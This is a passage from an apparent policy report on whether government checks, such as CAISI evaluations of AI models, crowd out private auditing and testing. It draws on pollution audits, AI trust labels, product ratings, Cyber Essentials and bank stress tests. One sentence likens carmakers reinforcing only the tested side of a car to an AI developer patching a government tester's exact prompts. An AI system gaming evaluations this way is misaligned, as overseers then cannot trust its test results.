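Under the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the report contained, enough to cover the work with a small margin. Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. In the second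 year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year the engineers also measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, a level that looked compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

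The new system cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution for the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system were also emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution than the others. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the board's penalties, which gave plants reason to respond to honest reports mainly when their readings were far above the limit. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 per cent of the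 time when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the results, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

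The official check in Gujarat was aimed at the auditor, unlike the public signals in the models of crowding out. Re-measuring one reading in five cannot replace the other four, but it gives the auditor a reason to take them properly. Before the experiment, the board's review of incoming audits was mostly a formality because it did not believe them. The public and private checks were complements, since private auditors still did most of the measuring and the back-checks gave the board reports worth reading.

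The result has a limit that matters for AI, because the law obliged plants to have audits and they couldn't respond to better official checking by buying fewer. About 70 per cent of plants filed reports under each system. The experiment measured the quality of private assurance, but not how much of it firms would buy if they had a choice. A direct test of whether official checking replaces private audits would also need a group of plants measured only by the state, which the experiment didn't include.

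AI developers, like the plants, often choose their outside evaluators and decide how much access to give them. Under a similar arrangement, CAISI or UK AISI would rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests and tie the evaluator's fees or future work to how well the results match. This would be harder to run than the plant audits, because two teams testing the same AI agent may honestly disagree if they choose different methods, whereas engineers sampling the same chimney use the same instruments and a numerical limit. CAISI also has no power like that of the Gujarat board, which could have a plant's electricity disconnected.

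### Whether a label raises trust

In most experiments on AI labels, participants read about a product, some or all of them see a label, and they rate how much they trust the product. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran an early experiment with 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census on age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or a loan decision, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label that requires an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if they carried it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Everyone saw the label, so the study had no comparison group, and participants who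 rated the same systems before and after seeing it could have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, dealt with this problem by showing the label to some participants and not to others, at random. In the first of their three experiments, 128 people imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob. Those who saw a certification label rated its competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label added 2.1 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI added 2.6. The third used 846 people whom a survey firm selected to resemble the British population. The average competence rating was 5.1 with the detailed label and 4.3 without it, and intention to use the system was 4.0 against 3.4. The effect was about as large for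 a music recommender as for the hiring system. The third experiment is probably the best guide, since the first two relied on acquaintances and social media for volunteers and had many students among them.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. The results may differ from those of de Almeida and colleagues because of how the researchers described the issuer. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group, which are reassuring credentials. If the effect depends on trust in the issuer, a government label would mainly reassure people who already trust the government on this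 subject.

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) is the closest study for connected devices. Its 100 participants saw fictional smart fridges and voice assistants from fictional brands, some with a label that used traffic-light colours to grade the product's trustworthiness from low to high. Trust, willingness to use the product and the price participants put on it all rose with the grade. Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling grade.

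That last finding conflicts with the unraveling argument, which depends on buyers treating silence as proof of the lowest quality. In Pfeuffer's experiment, the maker of a poor fridge would do better to leave the label off. The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues suggests this might change once buyers have seen a rival with a label. Participants also rated a second system, which the researchers described as having no certification. Those who had a certified system to compare it with rated the uncertified system's competence 0.3 points lower than those who saw no certified system, and were less inclined to use it. This penalty was less than half the size of the gain from being certified.

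### Trust in things the label does not cover

The label experiments show some signs that people mistook a narrow pass for a general one, though none was designed to measure this.

The Swiss label covers security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Its reliability criteria cover things such as keeping the service running, so a hiring tool could receive the label even if it often picked the wrong candidate. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label did not address accuracy and warned that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two had expected "fair user interaction" to mean what it covers. In the survey, 71 per cent said that they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had the label, but only 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least 15 per cent of the sample would be more likely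 to accept the decision without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns.

In an earlier study, Pfeuffer used the same traffic-light graphic to grade only data security and privacy, and found that it raised trust in the whole product. Some of that increase is reasonable, since privacy is part of what makes a voice assistant trustworthy, but the study can't show how much was excessive. In the 2026 experiment, good grades improved opinions of the product but did not change opinions of the brand.

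De Almeida and colleagues measured trust in a hiring system's competence separately from trust in its goodwill and integrity, using statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being" for the latter. In the large British sample, the label raised trust in goodwill and integrity by about 0.9 points, slightly more than it raised trust in competence. This is odd because an audit can check whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly but can hardly certify that it cares about them.

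A better test, which none of these three studies ran, would show buyers a label that plainly covers one risk and then ask them about a second risk that it leaves out.

### Whether people check less

Very little evidence exists on whether people check less after they see a label. The website OwnYourAI has an automated summary of a 2026 experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues with 644 participants. According to the summary, certification at first made people trust an AI system more and be less vigilant, but the effect faded as they used the system. When a certified system turned out to be unreliable, its users lost trust more sharply than people who had seen no certificate. This result deserves less weight than the others here because the summary is second-hand.

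If this result holds up, a doctor who uses a certified AI tool every day would notice its errors and grow watchful again, but a hospital that signs a three-year contract because of the certificate would do so when vigilance is lowest. Being less vigilant also differs from testing less. Reading an answer less carefully saves a few seconds, whereas cancelling a company's outside evaluation is a budget decision that several people have to approve.

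### Small stakes and missing buyers

The Strasbourg students earned about 24 euros each for an hour and a half, and the Swiss survey paid three francs. Nobody in the label studies could lose a job or a contract by trusting the wrong system, because the job applications and fridges were hypothetical. Under the buyer's rule, people should check more when the stakes are real. The Gujarat study is the exception, since it involved working auditors, actual fees and plants that could lose their electricity.

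Professional buyers could be less easily swayed than survey participants, because they can read a technical report and have colleagues whose job is to question it. They could also be more easily swayed, because an underwriter who follows an official result can use it to defend the decision if the insurance policy goes wrong. The label experiments recruited students and the general public, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

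The labels in these studies came from a foundation or were not attributed to a named government, and no published experiment appears to have varied whether a government had evaluated an AI model. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by giving insurance underwriters identical files on an AI product, adding a summary of a CAISI evaluation to half of them at random, and offering everyone an independent test at a realistic price. Comparing how many underwriters in each group bought the test would directly measure crowding out. A third group, whose summary also included CAISI's methods, would show whether publishing the methods restores private testing.

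## Studies of product ratings, safety marks and government-backed certificates

Governments have graded restaurants, nursing homes, refrigerators and cars for decades, so researchers can study purchases that people made with their own money. Researchers can rarely choose which sellers get a label, so they use chance differences in timing or location to separate the label's effect from other differences between labelled and unlabelled sellers.

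Private checking takes a different form in each market. Diners rely on a restaurant's name or a friend's advice, car insurers run a crash laboratory, and companies send questionnaires to potential suppliers. Dranove and Jin write that published quality information both complements and substitutes for other ways of assuring quality.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In late 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles. Within weeks the county voted to require restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window starting in January 1998. Inspectors already scored kitchens out of 100, but few diners saw the scores. Under the new rule, a score of 90 or more earned an A, the 80s a B and the 70s a C, and a restaurant that scored below 70 had to post its numerical score.

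Jin and Phillip Leslie measured the effect in "The Effect of Information on Product Quality" (2003). The county could require the cards immediately only in the areas it governed directly, and its cities adopted them at different times. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare restaurants that had to post grades with similar restaurants that, in the same months, did not. Inspection scores rose where the cards appeared. Diners also began to respond to hygiene. Sales rose by about 6 per cent at A restaurants, hardly changed at B restaurants and fell by about 1 per cent at C restaurants.

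Restaurant hygiene scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner or because inspectors are more lenient, and many restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. To rule out leniency as the only explanation, Jin and Leslie checked hospital records and found that admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. For years this was the best-known evidence that a simple public grade could make people safer.

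Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed the claim that restaurant grade cards had reduced foodborne illness in "New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading" (2019). They extended the hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report to the state. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, so illness there was going to fall as the outbreak faded. When they ran the same comparison on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

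This criticism does not undermine the findings on sales and scores, but the hospital data no longer help to show how much of the rise in scores was real. In "Fudging the Nudge" (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, Ho had already found reasons to doubt the grades. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score at one inspection did little to predict its score at the next.

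The grades had little private checking to displace, because a diner can't inspect a kitchen. The main private assurance was a chain's interest in protecting its reputation. In a later paper, "Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene" (2009), Jin and Leslie found that chains kept cleaner kitchens, and that the grade cards brought significant improvements despite this incentive.

### Nursing home stars

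Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, had published inspection results and clinical measures for nursing homes for years before it condensed them into a rating of one to five stars in December 2008. Since most of the underlying facts were already public, a shift in admissions after that date suggests that the stars themselves had an effect. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found in "Changes in Consumer Demand Following Public Reporting of Summary Quality Ratings" (2016) that one-star homes typically lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6 per cent.

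Government inspectors produced only part of Medicare's star rating for nursing homes. In the early years, the homes reported their own staffing and most of their clinical results, such as how many residents had bedsores. Medicare started with the inspectors' stars and added or subtracted stars for staffing and clinical results. A home with three stars from the inspectors could therefore gain two more, largely from data it had reported itself, and advertise itself as a five-star home.

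Some nursing homes did inflate the figures used in their ratings. In "Winning at All Costs" (2018), Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal compared Californian homes' reports with other records and estimated that at least 6 per cent had probably inflated their figures. Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues (2020) checked one measure directly by searching hospital billing records for residents who had suffered major injuries in falls. Nursing homes had reported only 57.5 per cent of those falls. Such widespread underreporting damages the rating more than a few dishonest homes do, because a home that records its falls carefully looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. In 2018 Medicare began to take staffing figures from payroll records, which are harder to inflate.

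It is harder to tell how far the stars displaced private judgement. Families had made little use of the detailed measures, so the stars had little careful reading to replace. When Konetzka and Marcelo Perraillon interviewed families in 2016, they found that few knew of the website and that some distrusted its data at first. Nobody seems to have measured whether families who did rely on the stars visited fewer homes before choosing. Medicare also came to rely on the stars. Some of its payment programmes waive the usual rule that a patient must spend three days in hospital before Medicare pays for nursing home care, but only for homes with at least three stars. The waiver gives the rating some of the value that Partnoy called a regulatory licence, and gives homes another reason to inflate it.

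### Energy Star

A refrigerator sold in the United States may carry two official labels. The compulsory yellow EnergyGuide label shows its estimated yearly running cost. The voluntary Energy Star, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1992, shows only that the model beat an efficiency threshold. From April 2008 a full-size refrigerator had to use at least 20 per cent less electricity than the legal maximum to earn the star, up from 15 per cent. Models that met the old threshold but not the new one lost the star although the refrigerators themselves had not changed, which helps to separate the effect of the star from the effect of a refrigerator's own features.

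When a refrigerator carries both labels, researchers can see whether shoppers use the simple one instead of the detailed one. Sébastien Houde studied refrigerator purchases in "How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information" (2018) and concluded that shoppers fall into three groups. Some rely mainly on the star, some rely mainly on running costs, and the rest respond to neither.

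This is the clearest case in any of these markets of people using an official mark in place of better information that was free and in front of them. Relying on the mark usually cost buyers little and was often reasonable. If two starred refrigerators use 400 and 330 kilowatt-hours a year, the second saves about $8 a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and many people would rather not spend the time working that out. The buyer's rule predicts this behavior when so little is at stake.

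In "Bunching with the Stars" (2022), Houde shows that refrigerator models cluster at the Energy Star threshold and that manufacturers charge more for models with the star. Beating the threshold by a wide margin gains a manufacturer nothing among shoppers who look only at the star.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested the Energy Star certification programme by setting up four fake companies and submitting 20 fake products. The programme certified 15 of them, rejected two and did not respond on the other three. The certified products included a petrol-powered alarm clock and an "air cleaner" made from a space heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper stuck to it. At the time most makers certified their own products, and officials often did not check the claims closely. Two of the fake firms then heard from real companies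 that had found them on the official list of partners and wanted to buy their products, apparently because they took the list as proof that somebody had checked.

The EPA responded by requiring private tests. From 2011, makers had to have their products tested in an accredited laboratory and the results reviewed by an independent certifier. Certifiers also retest a share of the models on sale each year. The scandal therefore led to more third-party testing, but makers bought it because the EPA had made it a condition of the Energy Star label. The rule played a similar part to the back-checks in Gujarat, although the EPA introduced it only after auditors had exposed the programme's weaknesses.

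### Government stars and insurers' crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, began publishing crash test results in the late 1970s and presenting them as star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, started its own frontal crash ratings in 1995, when the government's ratings were already well established. This suggests that public results do not always displace private testing.

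Insurers began their own crash tests because the government's frontal test did not represent many real crashes. In the government's test, the whole width of the car strikes a rigid wall at 35 miles an hour. In many real crashes only part of the front hits the other vehicle, and the car's structure absorbs less of the force. The insurers' test drove 40 per cent of the front into a deformable barrier at 40 miles an hour. In 2003 they added a side test in which the striking barrier was as tall as the front of a pickup truck or SUV, because the government's barrier resembled an ordinary car. By then nearly every new car earned four or five stars in the government's frontal test, so the stars did little to help buyers choose. The regulator made its ratings harder to earn from the 2011 model year.

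The insurers' ratings also missed some weaknesses. In 2012 the institute added a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 models in response. The institute then took seven small SUVs that had earned its top mark in this test and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson earned the top mark again. Three earned the second grade, two the third, and the Toyota RAV4 the lowest. A couple of the models had visible extra reinforcement only on the driver's side.

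Each published result for the RAV4 was accurate, but a passenger still had reason to feel misled, because manufacturers had strengthened the part of the car that the test measured. The institute began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and soon required a good result there for its highest award. Without that retest, buyers would have kept assuming the two sides were alike. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it patched the exact prompts a government tester used but left similar ones working, and only a tester who varied the prompts would find out.

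Dranove and Jin credit a disclosure requirement with fostering a stricter rule. In 2000 Congress required ratings of cars' rollover risk, and in 2005 it called for minimum rollover standards.

The evidence that car safety ratings changed behavior is stronger for manufacturers than for buyers. Carmakers redesigned 97 models, which shows that they expected buyers to care about the ratings but not that buyers did. The evidence on private testing is more straightforward. One family can't crash a car to see whether it is safe, but insurers pay for injuries across millions of cars and gain if manufacturers build safer ones, so tests that the government doesn't run are worth paying for. Insurers who cover losses from AI models have a similar reason to test.

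### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is the closest parallel to a government mark for AI models, because companies use it to judge one another and because it comes with insurance. The government launched it in 2014. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) owns it, and the company IASME runs it through several hundred private certifiers. A certificate covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the ordinary certificate, a certifier reviews a company's own answers to a questionnaire. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

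Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, is based mainly on a survey of 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. Among the holders, 35 per cent gave a contractual requirement as their main reason for first certifying, another 17 per cent gave a customer's requirement, and 16 per cent gave a wish to improve their security. Central government has required the certificate since the scheme's early days for contracts that involve personal information or certain technical services.

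Certificate holders are less demanding of their own suppliers. 15 per cent require suppliers to have the certificate and plan to continue doing so, although 45 per cent consider it when judging the risk a supplier poses.

Few British businesses hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the official total of 61,430 certificates for the year to June 2026, which counts companies with Cyber Essentials Plus twice because they must first get the ordinary certificate. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the security company CyberSmart, removes this double counting and reduces the total to 46,245. It estimates that these cover 3.3 per cent of British businesses with employees, including 52 per cent of large employers and 1.4 per cent of firms with fewer than ten staff. Only 12 per cent of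 companies know of the scheme, according to ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026).

### Where the 92 per cent comes from

Ministers' preferred evidence for the Cyber Essentials scheme is an insurance statistic. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech from October 2024, the cyber security minister, Clark, said that organisations with the certificate were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim than those without, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024) had published the figure the month before as 92 per cent fewer claims. The difference matters because a smaller group of policyholders would make fewer claims even if its members were just as likely to claim.

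The source is the company that provides the scheme's free insurance, as NCSC official Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. An organisation qualifies if its certificate covers the whole organisation, it is based in Britain and its turnover is below £20 million. It must then opt in. The policy pays up to £25,000. Anne W mentions no adjustment for differences in size, industry or anything else between organisations with certificates and those without.

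Earlier versions of the figure were lower. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) said that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60 per cent less likely to claim. The following year's review gave 80 per cent, using claims from 2022 and comparing organisations with the same insurance policy. By these figures, for every 100 claims by uncertified firms, an equal number of certified firms made 40, then 20, then 8. The scheme relied on the same five controls throughout, and they are unlikely to have become five times as effective within about two years. A change in which firms the insurer compared, or year-to-year swings in a small number of claims, would explain the trend more easily.

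### How a selection effect could produce the gap

A selection effect is a difference between certified and uncertified firms that people mistake for a result of certification, though it existed beforehand. Suppose careful firms make 1 claim a year for every 100 policies and careless firms make 15. Only careful firms get certificates, and four-fifths of the uncertified firms are careless. Certified firms then make 1 claim per 100 policies and uncertified firms make 12.2, so certified firms make 92 per cent fewer claims even though the certificate prevents none.

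If the certificate has no effect, a 92 per cent gap requires a very large difference between careful and careless firms. But the gap is also 92 per cent if careless firms make 3.5 claims instead of 15 and the certificate prevents three-quarters of the claims that a careful firm would otherwise make. The published figure alone therefore can't show whether the certificate is useless or very good.

Pye Tait Consulting's survey gives some reason to suspect that organisations already inclined towards good security were more likely to certify. Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have put the five controls in place without certifying. Pye Tait Consulting suggests that they may be "more predisposed to being cyber secure", or may be overconfident. If the holders are right, certification mostly reflected security measures they would have taken anyway.

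Insurance adds a second kind of selection. A certified firm gets its policy free by opting in, whereas a firm that buys cover often does so because it expects trouble. The two groups could claim at very different rates even if their defences were identical. Some firms with a free policy may also forget they have it.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) matched 805 workplaces that adopted OHSAS 18001, a certified safety system, with 12,297 that did not. The adopters' risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower two years before they were certified. Three years afterwards it was 15 per cent lower, so the researchers detected no further fall. Dyreborg and colleagues point out that firms may have improved while preparing for certification, in which case the certificate did some good before it was awarded.

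Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found a more favourable result for the same standard in American data. The standard attracted workplaces that were already safer, and their injuries fell further after certification. A buyer who only wants to pick a safe supplier can use the certificate even if certification does not reduce injuries, but a government that wants to make suppliers safer needs that reduction.

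The selection effect in the workplace study was far smaller than 92 per cent, and Cyber Essentials probably does prevent some attacks. A 2015 laboratory-style study by Jose Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, found that the five controls protected against 99 per cent of the internet-exploitable vulnerabilities it examined. That result doesn't depend on which firms apply, but it assumes that firms set up the controls properly, and the ordinary certificate relies on the firm's own account of its controls. St James's Place, a wealth manager, made the Plus certificate compulsory across its network of advisers and reported a fall of around 80 per cent in security incidents, according to IASME. Because the certificate was compulsory, the fall can't be due to careful firms volunteering. But the company counted its own incidents and had no comparison group, so other improvements over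 the same years could explain part of the fall.

A better test may now be possible. In November 2026 the government cut the price of certification for small and medium-sized businesses by 75 per cent, to between £80 and £125 before tax. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) adds that companies that have signed a government pledge on cyber security can refer groups of their smaller suppliers for free certificates. These offers should bring in firms that would not otherwise have sought certification. If the claims gap narrows sharply as they join, selection explained much of it. Officials could measure the certificate's effect directly by allocating some of the free certificates by lottery.

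### How much checking the certificate saves

Pye Tait Consulting also asked certificate holders how long they spend checking a potential supplier's security, a rare attempt to measure how far a government-backed mark displaces private checks. Of those who answered, 60 per cent did some checking. They spent an average of 264 minutes on a supplier without a certificate, and estimated that they saved 58 minutes when the supplier had the ordinary certificate and 84 minutes when it had Plus.

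| Size of the buyer | Minutes spent on an uncertified supplier | Time saved if the supplier has the ordinary certificate | Time saved if it has Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 staff | 216 | 31% | 36% |
| 10 to 49 staff | 234 | 21% | 32% |
| 50 to 249 staff | 324 | 18% | 33% |
| 250 staff or more | 312 | 16% | 25% |

On average, the mark replaced between a fifth and a third of buyers' checking work. Buyers rightly relied more on the level that involves independent testing. The smallest buyers cut their checking the most and the largest cut it the least, which fits the prediction that buyers with more to lose keep checking. These figures are respondents' rough estimates from memory, with between 58 and 84 respondents in each size group, and Pye Tait Consulting warns that it could not verify them.

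Responses also varied a good deal around the average. Just under half of the buyers who checked suppliers said the ordinary certificate saved them time. In interviews, some certified companies complained that their customers' questionnaires were no shorter. One large business said it had never received a questionnaire that let a certified company skip the remaining questions. Some customers, particularly those abroad who don't know the British scheme, still ask for ISO 27001, a broader international standard for managing information security.

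Over half of the interviewed holders said going through the scheme had led them to check their suppliers more. Around three-quarters of the surveyed holders had also taken security measures beyond the five controls, and some had paid for penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. The scheme therefore seems to complement private assurance, although a firm that cares about security is likely to buy both the certificate and the test anyway. Other organisations had little private assurance for the scheme to displace. The certificate was the only outside check on security for 53 per cent of holders, and 72 per cent of organisations that had never held one used no other scheme or standard either. Computer Weekly's *Government wages cyber campaign as half the UK’s SMEs are breached* (2026) cites a government survey in which only 28 per cent of medium and large businesses had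 formally assessed a supplier in the past year.

Insurers have hardly used the certificate to replace their own questions. CyberSmart's breakdown of the official data shows that about 2 per cent of applicants in the year to June 2026 gave an insurer's requirement as their reason for certifying. Yet *Insuring Resilience* (2025), a study for the British government, found that 65 per cent of the small and medium-sized firms it surveyed had to meet specific security requirements for cyber cover, and half of those spent between £5,000 and £25,000 doing so. Only 104 of the 9,000 firms contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 65 and 2 per cent would remain even with a large error.

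One reason may be that the certificate leaves out things that insurers care about. A parliamentary question in April 2026 asked the government to align the scheme with insurers' standards, starting with backups, the spare copies of data that let a company recover from an attack. The minister replied that the government was talking to insurers and brokers (Narayan, 2026, *Cybersecurity*). A firm with all five controls but no backups can get a certificate and still make a very large insurance claim.

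### When a certificate counts most

*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) compares nearly identical listings on eBay's British site, some from sellers with the "top rated seller" badge and some from sellers without it. Buyers preferred sellers with the badge, and the effect was stronger where few rival sellers had it, where many sellers competed, and for sellers with a short record. Because eBay is a private company and based the badge on past service to customers, the study is better evidence of who gains from a certificate than of how much a government mark is worth.

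A buyer learns more from a badge when they know nothing about the seller than when they can read 10,000 reviews. Dranove and Jin write that, according to conventional wisdom, strong reviews in Consumer Reports were critical to the success of Japanese carmakers in the United States in the 1970s, when Americans did not yet know the brands. A published government result would therefore probably help a small AI developer more than OpenAI or Google, whose customers have years of experience with their models. It would also help less once every rival had one. Cyber Essentials is still rare enough among tiny firms to distinguish those that have it, but it can't do much for a large employer when half of its peers have it.

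### Where official marks replaced private judgement

Energy Star displaced private judgement most clearly, because some shoppers relied on the star and ignored the running cost printed beside it. They risked losing a few dollars a year by doing so. Cyber Essentials displaced some private judgement, mostly among small buyers, while insurers and many large customers kept asking their own questions. The government's crash ratings displaced very little, since insurers went on to develop a larger set of tests covering what the ratings missed. Marks for restaurants and nursing homes changed customers' choices, but most of those customers had not been checking much beforehand, and no study measured whether they checked less afterwards.

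The size of the buyer's loss explains much of this pattern, but it does not explain why two companies approached the GAO's fake manufacturers, or why families chose a five-star nursing home whose stars came from its own reports. A poor nursing home can do great harm, yet families relied on the rating because they had no good way to check for themselves and no institution like the insurers' crash laboratory to check for them. Most organisations that buy AI models will be more like those families than the insurers on questions that only a specialist can test.

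## Studies of banks, credit ratings and audit firms

Investors leave much more evidence of how carefully they research their choices than families choosing a nursing home do. Share prices move within minutes of news, analysts publish forecasts under their own names, and lenders charge interest that reflects their opinion of a borrower. Economists have used these records to measure what happens to private judgement when a public body tests banks, writes private ratings into its rules, guarantees deposits or inspects auditors.

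### Bank stress tests

In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) estimated how much each of the 19 largest American banking groups would lose in a deeper recession. Supervisors normally keep their opinion of a bank secret, but on 7 May the Fed published the results for each bank. Ten lacked enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors and lenders. Those ten and several stronger groups then raised $100 billion in new shares.

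The Fed later made the exercise annual. It writes a scenario, such as a severe recession with falling house prices, and runs each bank's loans and trading positions through its own models. For each bank it publishes projected income, losses by type of loan, trading losses, and the ratio of capital to assets at the start, at its lowest point and at the end. Readers could therefore learn far more than whether a bank had passed, including how comfortably it passed and which loans would lose it the most money. In the years studied below, the Fed also ruled on each bank's plans for dividends and share buybacks, usually about a week later.

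Researchers usually measure the effect of such news with an event study, which tracks how prices or trading move when the news comes out. They estimate what a share would have earned given the market's movement that day, and attribute the difference between that and its actual return to the news. Averaging across banks can hide the effect. If good results raise one bank's share price by 3 per cent and bad results lower another's by 3 per cent, the average is zero even though investors reacted to both.

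Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2015; final version published in a finance journal in 2017), avoided this by averaging the size of the moves regardless of direction. They studied the nine dates from 2009 to 2015 on which the Fed released results. The table compares the average three-day move around a release with the average in ordinary months. For the 2009 test, the ordinary months are those after the release, because prices were so turbulent before it.

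| Banks and dates | Average move around a release | Average move in ordinary months |
|---|---|---|
| Tested banks, all nine dates | 2.75% | 1.52% |
| Tested banks, without 2009 | 2.04% | 1.31% |
| Other large banks, all nine dates | 2.38% | 1.80% |
| Other large banks, without 2009 | 1.68% | 1.48% |

Trading in the tested banks' shares rose as well. The price of insurance against their default hardly moved after 2009, perhaps because investors thought the Fed's hypothetical recessions were unlikely. Share prices reacted more at banks with low capital measured at market value and at those that had lost the most in the crisis, where outsiders had more to learn.

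Releasing the Fed's test results can move prices by telling investors about the banks or about how the Fed will treat them. Flannery and colleagues tried to separate these effects by studying banks that the Fed had not tested. Banks whose shares usually moved with those of tested banks reacted more, but banks large enough to be tested soon did not react more than the rest. Investors therefore seem to have learned something about the condition of banks as well as how the Fed would treat them.

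### Whether analysts stopped looking

An official result can move prices and still discourage people from doing their own research. Goldstein and Sapra warned in "Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?" (2014) that publishing the results might reduce traders' incentive to gather information, which would leave supervisors with less to learn from prices. They still favoured publication because they thought it made the financial system more stable.

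Flannery and colleagues tested the warning using data on equity analysts, who research companies and forecast their profits for investors. They compared tested banks with other banks that had more than $10 billion of assets, using forecasts from 2006 to 2015. After the 2009 test, coverage rose by about three analysts per bank across the industry, and the banks in that test gained more than four additional analysts each. Banks that joined the programme in 2014 gained about one more than the rest. Forecasts did not become less accurate, and analysts disagreed with one another about as much as before.

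This study by Flannery and colleagues is the most direct test of crowding out in finance, and it found none. However, investors had many reasons to watch the largest banks after 2008, and the comparison banks were much smaller. The number of analysts also doesn't show how much original work each one does. The researchers note that few banks failed a test after 2009 and that conditions were fairly calm, so a worse period might produce a different result. Two of the three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is part of the system that runs the tests.

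Heitz and Wheeler (2021), in *Bank Stress Test Disclosures, Private Information Production, and Price Informativeness*, found the opposite at smaller banks. From 2015 to 2017, banks with $10 billion to $50 billion of assets had to publish the results of stress tests that they ran themselves on the Fed's scenario. About 16 analysts covered a typical bank in this group beforehand. Once publication began, that number fell by 0.8, or about 5 per cent, relative to banks below $10 billion, which were exempt.

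Nearly all the lost coverage came from experienced analysts. Those who dropped a disclosing bank had been making forecasts for 12.1 years on average, compared with 10.6 for those who stayed, although at the smaller banks the less experienced analysts left. The remaining forecasts became more similar but no more accurate. The banks' share prices also followed the overall market more closely, which Heitz and Wheeler take as a sign that prices contained less information about each bank.

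A more benign explanation is that the banks were now providing, at little cost, information that analysts had previously spent money to gather. Heitz and Wheeler reasoned that if so, investors would know how risky each bank's assets were, and the sensitivity of its share price to the market would become more stable. They found that it became, if anything, slightly less stable, although the evidence was weak.

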